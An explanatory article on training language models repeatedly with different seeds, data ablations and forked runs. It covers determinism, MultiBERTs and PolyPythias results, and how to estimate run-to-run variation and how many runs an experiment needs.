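# Repeated Training Runs with Varied Seeds and Data as Experiments on How AI Models Develop

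## What it means to train a model again with something changed

An AI model is the product of a training run, a long computation that starts with random numbers and adjusts them step by step to fit a large body of data. Anyone with the code, the data and enough computing power can repeat the run with one thing changed and compare the two models. A researcher can therefore test, at least in principle, whether a trait such as a skill, a bias or a habit of phrasing came from the data, the training method or chance. People who study human or animal development can't restart an individual's life this way, so they rely on twins, adoptions and litters bred to be alike.

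### How a training run changes a model

A language model consists mostly of weights, which are numbers that each set how strongly one unit in a network acts on another. A small research model has millions of weights, and a large one has hundreds of billions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by an international group of experts, describes training as adjusting these weights whenever the model makes mistakes.

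Before training the weights are random and the model's output is gibberish. A single training step then goes like this. The software takes a batch of text, and at every position the model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A loss function turns those probabilities into one number, which is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. The software works out the gradient, meaning how much the loss would rise or fall if each weight moved slightly, and then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. For weights $\theta_t$ at step $t$, a batch $B_t$ and a step size $\eta$ (the learning rate), the simplest version is

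$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t; B_t)$$

In practice, the optimiser, the part of the software that updates the weights, also keeps running averages of past gradients for each weight. Each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so a change made early in training affects every later step.

Developers group these steps into stages, and each stage starts from the last checkpoint of the one before. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at some point in training. The K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence lays out a typical sequence in *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of six open models. In pretraining, the first stage and the one that takes most of the computing, the largest of the six learned to predict the next token across 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing.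 Midtraining kept the same objective for about 1.9 trillion further tokens of more carefully chosen material, such as long documents, worked reasoning and records of models using tools. (The word is fairly new and people use it loosely. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that it has no standard definition and settles on any phase between pretraining and post-training.)

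Post-training turns the result into an assistant. In one part, the model learns to imitate good answers. The other part is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, narrower set of data. Developers do it during post-training, and outside researchers do it to finished models they have downloaded, often just to run an experiment. An experiment that repeats fine-tuning repeats only the last stretch of a model's development. Every run starts from the same pretrained weights, so all the runs share any effects of chance in pretraining, and repeating the fine-tuning can't reveal those effects.

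### What a seed fixes and what it leaves open

Training needs random numbers, which the software gets from a pseudo-random generator. The generator turns one starting number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random but is the same whenever the seed is the same. Researchers therefore usually change the seed to vary the random parts of training.

In most recipes, the seed determines the starting weights (the initialisation) and the order of the data. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which presents a set of language models that differ in their seeds, defines it this way, as does *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025). The software used to train the PolyPythias models shuffles documents before packing them into fixed-length sequences, so a new seed also changes which documents end up side by side. Some recipes add dropout, which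 switches off a random share of the network's units at each step, and the seed then determines which units.

Researchers can separate these sources of chance. Thomas, in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*, set one seed before the program created the starting weights and a second before the first training step, so that he could vary the starting weights and the randomness in training independently. He also notes that the same seed gives the same starting weights only for the same network, because adding a component may change the order in which the program draws its random numbers and so change weights elsewhere in the network.

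A seed does not control how chips do arithmetic. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), part of the documentation for a widely used training library, warns that identical seeds do not guarantee identical results across software versions, platforms or types of processor. The main reason is rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision, so the order of a sum can change its result. If a machine keeps three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because each addition is rounded back down. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. A graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that does most training, splits a long sum across thousands of processing units that work in parallel, and different chips combine the pieces in different orders.

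In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) list further hardware differences that can change a training run. Some chips multiply and add in one operation and round once, while others use two operations and round twice. Some treat extremely small numbers as zero. An ordinary processor, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU also have different random number generators, so the same seed produces a different sequence on each.

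Staying on one machine doesn't remove the problem by default either. PyTorch may time several methods for the same calculation and pick the fastest, which can vary from run to run. In *Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights* (2026), reruns of a single seeded configuration ended with losses up to about 0.02 nats apart (the nat is the usual unit of loss), and such differences could determine whether some runs stalled at the start. Training can amplify these tiny disturbances, which is why Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) titled their study of the subject *The Butterfly Effect*.

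### Repeating a run exactly

Repeating a training run with the same seed, data, software and hardware can produce a model that is identical to the last bit. Thomas trained a model of 163 million parameters (roughly, weights) twice, more than a month apart, on two rented machines of the same type. Each run took about three hours and 24 minutes and covered about 3.3 billion tokens. He had expected the results to be close, but the two files of weights were bit-for-bit the same.

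Ordinary seeding was enough for him this time, but an earlier fine-tuning project of his had needed stricter settings. *eTracer* (2026), a paper on tracing a model's statements back to evidence, describes a fuller set of precautions, including forcing the library to use only deterministic methods. With these precautions, repeated runs on matching hardware gave identical losses at every step and identical final checkpoints.

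Donaghy and colleagues set out to make exact reruns possible without matching hardware. They distinguish determinism (the same result each time on one machine) from reproducibility (the same result, bit for bit, on different kinds of machine). For Open-1B, a model of 1.6 billion parameters trained on 400 billion tokens, they fixed the order of every sum and used one rounding convention on every chip. They also replaced the random generator with one that computes each draw directly from the seed and the draw's position in the sequence. Outsiders can replay any training step on their own equipment and compare its digital fingerprint with the published one. These changes made the run about five times slower than it would have been with optimised standard software on the same cluster.

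Most experiments on how models develop only need training to be deterministic on one type of machine. A researcher can then change one thing and know that nothing else differed at that moment. If a team skips the precautions that make training deterministic, rounding adds a little random variation to every run, beyond the variation from the seed.

### Three experiments on one small model

Suppose someone trains a small language model on 100,000 recipes, ten per step for 10,000 steps. Of these, 60,000 are Italian and give every quantity in grams, and 40,000 are American and use cups. None are Japanese. When asked for a Japanese rice dish, the finished model writes "200 grams of rice". Why did it use grams rather than cups?

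The model might write recipes in grams by chance. To find out how much chance matters, the researcher does repeat runs, preferably ten, using the same recipes and method but a different seed each time. The seed has to change because an exact repetition would give grams every time. If all ten models write grams, the data and the method together probably determine the choice. If seven write grams and three write cups, the first model's answer was partly an accident of its starting weights or of the order of the recipes in training. The spread of a trait across such runs is called its run-to-run variation.

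Now suppose that 5,000 of the Italian recipes are risottos, and the researcher suspects that these taught the model to give rice quantities by weight. A data ablation tests this by removing or altering a chosen part of the data and keeping the rest the same. Deleting the risottos would shorten the training and move the remaining recipes into different batches, so the two runs would differ in far more than risotto. It is cleaner to replace each risotto with another Italian recipe that has no rice, but the comparison is still between risotto and whatever replaced it. A different ablation would keep the risottos but convert their quantities to cups, which tests the effect of the units while keeping the rice.

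Suppose that after the swap only two models in ten write grams, down from seven. The risottos then contributed to the use of grams, but they may not be the only cause. A data ablation tests what a given part of the training data adds. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) explain this limit in *Rewriting History*, which presents a general procedure for such experiments. Statistical analysis is needed to determine how many runs it takes before a difference like seven against two is meaningful.

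To find out when an experience matters, a researcher can use forked runs, which continue from one checkpoint under different conditions. In the recipe example, the model trains on everything except the risottos until step 5,000, and the researcher saves a checkpoint. One copy then gets all the risottos over the next 500 steps, while the other gets them in the last 500. Both copies finish having trained on the same 100,000 recipes, and the first half of their training is identical. If only the second copy writes Japanese recipes that measure rice by weight, the timing is the likely reason. The comparison is not perfectly clean, because the other recipes have to shift a little to make room for the risottos. Forking at several checkpoints would show whether there is a period when the risottos have the most effect.

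Forks can also differ in content instead of timing, as in the interventions by Nadkarni and colleagues. They take a checkpoint, edit the relevant documents in the stretch of data that originally came next, train on the edited stretch, and compare the result with the original model at the same step. This requires both the weights and the optimiser's running averages from the checkpoint. Without the averages, the continuation will diverge from the original before the edited data have had any effect. Forking takes less compute than starting over, because the training before the checkpoint does not have to be repeated. However, the result comes from a single training history, and a checkpoint from another seed might respond differently.

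If a training run can be repeated exactly, researchers can fork it without a saved checkpoint. In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) trained 32 small models from scratch, four for each of eight seeds. The four runs that shared a seed were identical up to step 199, which the researchers confirmed by comparing fingerprints of the weights across the two machines they used. At step 200, they replaced one of 256 rows of text in three of the four runs, using different content in each, and left the fourth unchanged. Any later difference between an altered run and the unchanged run with the same seed therefore came from that row. Using eight seeds guards against mistaking a quirk of one training history for a general result.

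### In-distribution and out-of-distribution tests

All of these experiments depend on how the researcher tests the finished models. The standard test is in-distribution, meaning the test cases come from the same source as the training data. Kim and colleagues, for instance, measure loss on web text held out from the collection they trained on. The recipe researcher could do the same by setting aside 1,000 Italian and American recipes before training.

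An out-of-distribution test uses cases that differ in kind from the training data, like the Japanese dish. One model might have learned to use grams for Italian dishes and cups for everything else, while another learned to use cups for American dishes and grams for everything else. Both rules fit all 100,000 training recipes and the 1,000 set aside. They differ only on the Japanese dish, where the first model would measure the rice in cups and the second in grams. Ten repeat runs could therefore look the same on the in-distribution test but split seven to three on the out-of-distribution test, so a finding that a trait does not vary with the seed is hard to interpret without knowing which test the researcher used.

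The two are easy to tell apart in a model trained only on Italian and American recipes, but much harder in one trained on fifteen trillion tokens of web text, where almost any question may closely resemble something in the data. Small models with fully known training data are useful partly because the experimenter can say with confidence what was not in that data.

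## What can be concluded from one run, and from several

A sentence such as "BERT links doctors with men" can be a claim about one trained model or about the procedure that produced it. Testing the model settles the first claim. The second claim is that this architecture, data and training method tend to produce models with the trait, and one model is only a sample of one for that claim, however thoroughly anyone tests it. A company about to release a model mostly needs to know about that model. A researcher who wants to know whether the training data caused a bias needs to know about the procedure, as does a company that plans to train its model again.

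Thousands of papers report on the behaviour of BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018, and most of them rely on the same few released checkpoints. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) describes the kind of problem this causes. A researcher measures a gender bias of 0.35 in a BERT model, applies a remedy and measures 0.25. Hoping to do better, the researcher trains a new model with the remedy in place from the start, and this one scores 0.30. The remedy may work less well when applied from the start, or the new seed may have produced a more biased model and the remedy removed much of that bias. With only one run of each kind, the researcher cannot tell which explanation is right.

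### Twenty-five versions of BERT

To make it possible to answer such questions, Sellam and colleagues trained BERT from scratch 25 times on Wikipedia and a collection of books, changing only the seed. They released all 25 models for others to use.

On most standard tests, the original BERT scored within the range of the 25 new models, but it beat all of them at recognising duplicate questions and did worse than all of them on a reading comprehension test. Luck may partly explain this, but the training recipes also differed slightly. The new models trained for two million steps instead of one million, on a more recent version of the data. Models stopped at one million steps matched the original on reading comprehension but lagged behind it on other tests, so the length of training explains some of the gap.

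The 25 models are most useful for testing a change that a researcher can make to a finished model. The researcher applies it to all 25 and compares each altered model with its own earlier self. This is a paired comparison, and it helps because a seed that gave an unusually biased model usually leaves it more biased than average after the change too, so much of the luck cancels in the subtraction. If scores before and after have standard deviations $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ across seeds and a correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average difference over $n$ seeds is

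$$\frac{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}{n}$$

When two measurements have equal standard deviations and a correlation of 0.8, the variance of their difference is a fifth of what it would be with no correlation, so a fifth as many runs give the same precision.

Some changes rule out pairing. A different architecture, for example, can't start from the same weights. The researcher then makes an unpaired comparison between two separate groups of runs, which treats the correlation between them as zero. Sellam and colleagues consider this assumption safe because it understates the uncertainty only if the two groups' results are negatively correlated, and there is little reason to expect that. Sometimes the only baseline is a single number, such as a human score or the score of an old model that nobody has retrained. Repeat runs can then show where that number falls among the new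 models' scores, but not how much the old procedure's results vary.

### The Multi-Bootstrap

A score averaged over several models is uncertain because other seeds would have given other models and other test questions would have given other scores. Sellam and colleagues' Multi-Bootstrap estimates the uncertainty from both sources together. Like any bootstrap, it treats the sample as if it were the population and draws new samples from it.

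1. Score every model on every test question and put the results in a table, with a row for each question and a column for each pretraining seed.
2. Draw rows at random, putting each back before the next draw, until there are as many as in the original table. Some questions will appear twice or more and others not at all.
3. Draw columns in the same way.
4. Compute each drawn model's score on the drawn questions, and average over the models.
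5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times (Sellam and colleagues use 1,000). The spread of the resulting averages estimates the uncertainty of the original one.

In a paired comparison, both versions of the model get the same drawn rows and columns, and the researcher records the difference between the versions for each draw. In an unpaired comparison, the versions share the same rows but get separately drawn columns. The p-value for the claim that a change helps is the share of draws in which the change appears to hurt.

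The table needs this treatment because its cells are not independent. Twenty-five models that each answer 720 questions give 18,000 results, but results in the same column share a model and results in the same row share a question. A standard error calculated as if all 18,000 were independent would be far too small.

### How much gender bias does BERT have?

Sellam and colleagues tried the method on a remedy for gender bias that randomly swaps male and female pronouns in the training text. Their test has 720 sentences about 60 occupations, and the system has to work out whom a pronoun refers to. The bias score is the correlation between how the system treats the two genders for each occupation and the actual numbers of men and women in that job, with zero meaning no relation.

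The 25 unaltered models had nearly the same accuracy (62.6%, give or take 1.2 points), but their bias scores ran from about 0.1 to 0.7. Two people who each trained one model with the same recipe could therefore have reported opposite results, that BERT was nearly free of this bias or that the bias was severe. The puzzle's scores of 0.35, 0.25 and 0.30 are all well within that range.

The paired comparison still showed a clear drop in bias. Sellam and colleagues trained each of the 25 models for a further 50,000 steps on the altered text. Average bias fell from 0.423 to 0.261 (p = 0.001), and accuracy did not change significantly. The two sets of scores overlap, so an analysis that ignored the pairing would have given much weaker evidence.

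They then trained another 25 models on the altered text from the start, to see whether this reduced the bias further. The bias averaged 0.192 in these models, against 0.256 in the models that got the altered text only at the end (slightly different from the earlier 0.261 because it comes from a separate set of draws). Resampling both seeds and occupations gave a p-value of 0.132, which leaves it unclear whether the bias fell further. Resampling only the occupations gave 0.053, and resampling only the seeds gave 0.005, which they might have reported as a further reduction. More seeds would not fully solve the problem, because 60 occupations is a small sample however many models are tested.

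### What counts as a separate run

Each bias score required a small classifier on top of BERT, and Sellam and colleagues trained five for each pretrained model, 125 in all. These should be counted as 25 repetitions of BERT pretraining, not 125. When they averaged the five scores for each pretrained model, the averages had a standard deviation of 0.11. It would have been about 0.05 if the choice of pretrained model had made no difference. They then trained 25 more classifiers on each of five pretrained models, and two of these models still differed clearly, with average bias scores of 0.368 and 0.571.

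The arithmetic shows how little extra fine-tuning can do. Suppose that scores vary with standard deviation $\sigma_p$ between pretrained models and $\sigma_f$ between fine-tunings of the same model. With $k$ pretrained models, each fine-tuned $m$ times, the variance of the overall average is

$$\frac{\sigma_p^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_f^2}{km}$$

Raising $m$ shrinks only the right-hand term. If $\sigma_p$ is 3 points and $\sigma_f$ is 1 point, averaging a hundred fine-tunings of one pretrained model estimates the average result of the whole procedure with a standard error of 3 points. Averaging ten pretrained models, each fine-tuned once, gives a standard error of 1 point.

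In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) compared the effects of the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed. They trained 278 small models, differing only in seed, on statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two cities. They then fine-tuned each model to work out angles, using cities that were all in the Americas or all elsewhere, and tested it on questions that mixed the two groups. The models' final pretraining losses were within 5% of one another, but their best accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7% to 50%. Yang and Park also fine-tuned seven of the models 14 times each, with different seeds. For both good and poor models, the results varied much less than they did between pretraining seeds, and fine-tuning a poor model with another seed did not make it a good one. Only models on the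 border between good and poor were sensitive to the fine-tuning seed.

An analysis can avoid the problem by counting only independent runs. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) reuses 125 fine-tuned models from the MultiBERTs project but keeps only one per pretraining seed, which leaves 25 independent runs.

A subtler version of the mistake is to repeat only the end of pretraining. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports single runs because of their cost. To estimate the variation between runs, the researchers took a 1.6-billion-parameter model at 90% of its training and finished it three times on different data. The average benchmark score had a standard deviation of 0.1 points. This is a fair estimate of the variation that arises in the last tenth of training, but not of how far apart three models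 would be if they had differed from the first step.

### Starting weights and data order

A seed can also fail to vary everything the researcher thinks it varies. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough*, trained versions of a model for images and text with seeds 1, 2 and 3, and reported the standard deviation across the three. Their program passed the seed to the code that sets starting weights and dropout, but not to the code that shuffles the data, so all three runs went through 665,000 training examples in the same order. This error is easy to miss because nothing crashed and the spread looked normal. Liu and Wu disclosed it and gave a one-line fix that sets every random generator just before training begins. They argue that the reported spread is still a lower bound on the full spread.

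How much they missed depends on what each source of chance contributes. Kim and colleagues provide indirect evidence from small language models. They averaged the predictions of several models, which helps when the models make different mistakes. Varying only the starting weights, or only the data order, gave most of the benefit of varying both.

Telling whether the seed or the data matters more means comparing the standard deviations they produce, and a handful of runs is too few for that. A standard deviation estimated from five runs has a 95% interval from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. For two such estimates to differ significantly, one has to be about three times the other.

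Either source of randomness alone probably produces nearly the full spread. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets and Distributions*, repeated an earlier experiment in which changing a single bit of the starting weights led to as much disagreement between networks as using a new seed, and found that this depended on the length of training. If training magnifies any small difference until the runs differ as much as unrelated runs do, a second source of randomness would add little.

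This may be why earlier studies disagree. Jordan lists some in which the starting weights had the larger effect and one in which the data order did. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses PolyPythias models in which only one of the two varies, and tentatively concludes that data order adds somewhat more variation. Yang and Park's results suggest that there may be no general answer to which matters more. Yang and Park combined the starting weights of ten runs with the data orders of the same ten runs, and found that how good a run was depended on the combination. A good run's starting weights did not reliably do well with other data orders, nor did its data order with other starting weights.

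### Lucky seeds and lucky test questions

Even when the seed is varied correctly, equally good models can get different test scores, so the model with the highest score may not be better than the others. Jordan trained a small image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The networks averaged 94.42% accuracy on the 10,000 test images, and the best and worst were 1.4 points apart.

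Jordan tested whether seeds with high test scores had produced better networks by splitting the test images into two halves of 5,000. The network with the highest score on one half was no better than average on the other. The top quarter of networks on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 points. Picking the best seed would therefore have gained almost nothing on new images.

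The reason is that a network's errors on different images are nearly independent of each other. About 36.2% of the networks classified one particular image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two were unrelated, 21.97% should get both right, and 21.83% did. A test score is then like the number of heads from 10,000 coins, each with its own bias. Toss the same coins again and the number changes, though nothing about the coins has changed. If a share $\varepsilon_i$ of runs gets image $i$ wrong, this effect alone produces a variance of

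$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$$

where $n$ is the number of test images. For CIFAR-10 that gives a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and Jordan measured 0.149.

Real differences between models are what remains after subtracting this noise from the measured variance. Jordan's estimate is

$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{real}} = \frac{n}{n-1}\left(\text{measured variance} - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)\right)$$

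and it puts the real standard deviation at 0.033 points. The method also finds real differences when they exist. Networks that had gone through the training images only four times, instead of 64, had a measured standard deviation of 0.56 points, of which coin-tossing would explain 0.22. The real figure comes out at 0.52, because it is the variances that subtract.

For tasks with two possible answers, Jordan derives that the noise variance is roughly the error rate divided by twice the number of test questions. This assumes that when, say, 30% of runs give an answer, that answer is right about 30% of the time, which is approximately true in practice. A model with a 10% error rate on 1,000 questions would therefore vary by about 0.7 points from seed to seed even if every run were equally good, and many published improvements are about that size.

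The networks are still not interchangeable, since they get different images wrong. The result also has exceptions that matter for the study of traits. When Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, the real standard deviation between seeds was 0.034 points on ordinary test photographs and 0.257 on sketches of the same kinds of object. Jordan did not know why seeds differed more on images unlike the training data. Fine-tuning was another exception, as the larger version of BERT varied by a real 2.08 points between fine-tunings, ten times as much as the smaller one.

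When a system acts partly at random, the same weights can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so this chance variation also has to be subtracted from the differences between seeds. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of agents that navigate small simulated worlds, trained two architectures on the same 30 seeds. It separates the effect of the seed from the effects of map difficulty, of particular seeds doing better on particular maps, and of chance across repeated attempts. The same approach would suit a chatbot that words its answers differently each time.

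### How many runs are enough?

The number of runs needed depends on the size of the difference a researcher hopes to find, relative to the run-to-run variation. With $n$ runs in each of two conditions and a standard deviation of $\sigma$ in both, the difference between the averages has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. By the usual standard, a researcher accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference $\delta$. That requires $\delta$ to be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the false alarms plus 0.84 for the power), which gives

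$$n \approx 2 \times 2.8^2 \times \left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2 \approx 16\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

Detecting a difference as large as the standard deviation takes 16 runs per condition. Each halving of the difference quadruples that number, so a difference half as large takes 64. For a difference of two standard deviations the formula gives four, but it gives slightly too few runs when the number is this small, and five or six would be safer.

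For a trait that is either present or absent, the variance is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that a run produces it. Seven of ten recipe models wrote grams before the risottos were swapped out, and two of ten did afterwards. If the true probabilities are 70% and 20%, the average variance is 0.185 and the formula gives about 12 runs per condition, or a few more with an exact test, so the researcher's ten are not quite enough. A Fisher exact test, which calculates how often a split at least this uneven would arise by chance, gives a p-value of 0.07.

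A different calculation applies when a trait never appears. If each run has a probability $p$ of producing it, all $n$ runs will lack it with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting that to 5% gives the highest $p$ that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Runs, none with the trait | The trait's probability could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
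| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 6% |

We can learn almost nothing about the procedure from one clean run, and it takes about 300 to get the limit below 1%. The same table applies to a trait that appears in every run. If all ten recipe models had written grams, up to 26% of runs might still produce a model that writes cups. These limits also assume that the test always detects the trait when present.

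A small set of runs can easily miss a rare result. Of Yang and Park's 278 models, only 15 scored 30% or more on the mixed questions, and only three reached 40%. At those rates, a team that trained ten models would have had a 57% chance of getting none that scored 30% or more. A team that trained 50 would have had a 58% chance of getting none that reached 40%, and might have concluded that the recipe couldn't produce one.

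### Conclusions that a second seed overturned

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) describe fine-tuning models to reason in Greek, which hardly improved accuracy. For several weeks they treated this as a problem with the data and built five more training sets. They checked the effect of the seed only later, when they retrained one configuration of a 36-billion-parameter model from Alibaba and changed nothing else. The scores for three seeds were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The gap of 7.7 points was larger than every effect of data or recipe they had been interpreting, and they withdrew five conclusions they had already written down.

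The largest effect Kirouane and Petrocheilos found was 6.3 points. With a standard deviation of 4.4 points, the formula above gives about eight runs per condition to detect an effect of that size, and about 30 to detect one of 3.2 points. They wanted a 90% chance of detection, which raises the numbers to about 11 and 40, and they did not have the resources for either.

Three runs give only a rough estimate of the variation between runs: the 95% interval for the standard deviation of 4.4 points is 2.3 to 27.7 points. The low score looks more like an occasional breakdown than ordinary scatter, since that model failed to give its answer in the requested form on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two. One breakdown in three runs is compatible with a true rate from 1% to 91%. The experiment repeated only fine-tuning, so it doesn't measure any variation that pretraining would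 add.

Other traits barely varied between runs. All three models almost always reasoned in Greek, and their typical reasoning length ranged from 132 to 152 words. Researchers therefore have to measure run-to-run variation separately for each trait, because the same three runs can be useless for comparing accuracy but adequate for showing which language a model reasons in. One accuracy effect still held up, a difference of 6.9 points between training recipes. It is smaller than the gap between two seeds, but it is based on 15 separately trained models.

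*HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) reports a similar reversal on a smaller scale. In the submitted runs, which all used one seed, errors fell from 4.9% to 3.5% as the training set grew, which looked like a clear benefit of more data. Across three new seeds, the average error stayed at about 4% at every training set size.

Findings from a single run sometimes hold up when the run is repeated with new seeds. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) examines whether language models benefit from brief training on artificial symbol sequences before training on text. Its main experiments are single runs, but for the most important comparison, at three billion parameters, the researchers added two seeds per condition and paired the results by seed. The main benefit kept its direction and approximate size. A secondary benefit, in word-for-word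 retrieval of text, appeared in two seeds and reversed slightly in the third.

Estimating noise without repeat runs can also make researchers too cautious. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) tests combinations of design choices in small language models. With one run per combination, the researchers had to estimate the noise from the spread of the effects themselves, which gave 0.0102 nats. Repeat runs gave 0.0036, about a third as much, so the first estimate might have led them to dismiss real effects as noise. For the repeats, they ran 15 combinations twice and one other combination five times, then pooled the differences within each combination. Two seeds per combination are too few to confirm that the noise is about the same in all of them, but if it is, the pooled estimate is as precise as one from 20 runs of a single combination.

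## Repeated pretraining on the same data

If a team pretrains a language model again on the same data with a new seed, the second model usually gets almost the same average test scores as the first and learns things in much the same order. But the two models disagree on many individual questions, and only some of their internal parts correspond. Most of this evidence comes from small models, because a repeat run takes as much compute as the original.

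### Ten seeds at five sizes

The PolyPythias extend Pythia, a set of open models that originally had one training run per size. Van der Wal and colleagues added nine runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, for 50 runs in all. Every run used the same 300 billion tokens of English text, in 143,000 steps of about two million tokens each. Each new seed changed both the starting weights and the data order, so comparing these runs can't separate their effects.

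At each model size, runs with different seeds reached similar average accuracy on multiple-choice tests, apart from two runs at 410 million parameters. They also improved at similar times, with accuracy starting to rise above chance around step 1,000. Van der Wal and colleagues also trained probes, small classifiers that predict a property such as a word's part of speech from a model's internal activity. On seven such tasks, the probes' scores began to climb around step 1,000 and had mostly levelled off by step 10,000. The curves for different model sizes had an average correlation of 0.99.

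A flaw also recurred with each new seed. Accuracy fell between steps 10,000 and 100,000 at every model size except the largest. The drop appears in the median of ten runs, which suggests that the training recipe caused it, whereas a drop in a single run could have been bad luck. Earlier research had traced the flaw to a mismatch between the small internal representations of these models and the large vocabulary they have to predict.

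Gender bias is harder to interpret. Between steps 100 and 1,000, as the models began to learn grammatical gender agreement, they also shifted sharply towards words for men on a simple word-association test. The models went through this stage at about the same time, but their bias scores varied widely between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues attribute most of that spread to small, unreliable tests. They may be right, but the 25 versions of BERT really did differ in gender bias, so settling the question would require testing each model repeatedly on fresh sentences.

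### How often two runs give the same answer

Two models can both score 60% and still get different questions right. To measure this, van der Wal and colleagues used Cohen's κ (kappa), which corrects the rate of agreement for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would match by chance, given how often each model picks each option. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If both models pick each of four options equally often, $p_e$ is 25%, and a κ of 0.5 means that they give the same answer to 62.5% of the questions.

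Van der Wal and colleagues compared each model's answers with those of one reference run of the same size. Agreement peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there for the rest of training. They suspect that agreement peaked early because all the models gave the same wrong default answers before they had learned enough to differ.

If two models each got 60% of four-option questions right, independently of each other, and their mistakes were spread evenly over the wrong options, they would agree on about 41% of questions, for a κ of 0.22. The real models' κ of 0.5 is higher, probably because some questions are easier than others for every seed. They still disagree on roughly three questions in eight, so at these sizes a model's score is much better evidence about the recipe than any single answer is.

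### The two runs that went wrong

Van der Wal and colleagues found only two runs whose final scores were more than two standard deviations from the average for their size, seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million parameters. These were also the only runs with loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the training loss. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) compared the models' predictions and singled out the same two runs.

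The weights showed signs of trouble long before the scores did. Van der Wal and colleagues used a statistical model to sort checkpoints into five states, based on statistics such as the average size and spread of their weights. Healthy runs went through the states in order. The two bad runs entered one state too early, skipped the next and later fell back to an earlier one. The method doesn't yet work as an early warning, because it could predict final performance reliably only after at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps.

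Two failures in ten runs are compatible with a true failure rate from 3% to 56%. None of the 40 smaller models failed, which hints that larger models are less stable (Fisher exact test, p = 0.04), but nobody would have thought to make this comparison before seeing the results. A team that had trained only seed 4 would have concluded that the 410-million-parameter design was poor.

### When the models become more alike, and less

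Agreement on multiple-choice answers ignores most of what a language model predicts. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the full set of probabilities that PolyPythias models assign to the next token. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over pairs of seeds $\theta$ and $\theta'$ and over contexts $c$:

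$$D = \mathbb{E}_{\theta,\theta',c}\left[\sum_{s} p_\theta(s \mid c)\,\log\frac{p_\theta(s \mid c)}{p_{\theta'}(s \mid c)}\right]$$

The sum runs over every token $s$ in the vocabulary. $D$ is zero if the models always assign the same probabilities, and it grows as their probabilities diverge. Fehlauer and colleagues report $-D$, so a higher number means the models are more alike. Suppose that after "200" in a recipe, one model gives "grams" a probability of 70% and "cups" 30%, while another does the reverse. The divergence is then $0.7\log(0.7/0.3) + 0.3\log(0.3/0.7)$, or about 0.34 nats. If real recipes use the two units equally often here, both models have the same loss.

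Fehlauer and colleagues applied the measure to five seeds at each size, on 4,662 tokens of held-out text, and found four phases:

1. Until about step 16, the models predict nearly equal probabilities for all tokens. They are similar because none of them has learned anything.
2. From step 16 to step 256, they quickly become more alike. At this stage they learn how common each token is and mostly ignore the context, and the token frequencies are the same for every seed.
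3. From step 256 to about step 2,000, they quickly grow apart as they start using the context, each in its own way.
4. After that, the larger models slowly become more alike again. The smallest hardly do, and they finish about as far apart as they were at the start.

The loss falls throughout, even in the third phase, so every model gets closer to the real text while the models get further from one another. This can happen because there are many ways to be equally wrong, as in the recipe example. Models have less room to differ as they improve, since a perfect model could make only one set of predictions. This may be why larger models end up more alike. The effect of size is probably stronger than the results show, because the five seeds include seed 3, one of the two bad runs. Four of the ten pairs at 410 million parameters therefore include a damaged model.

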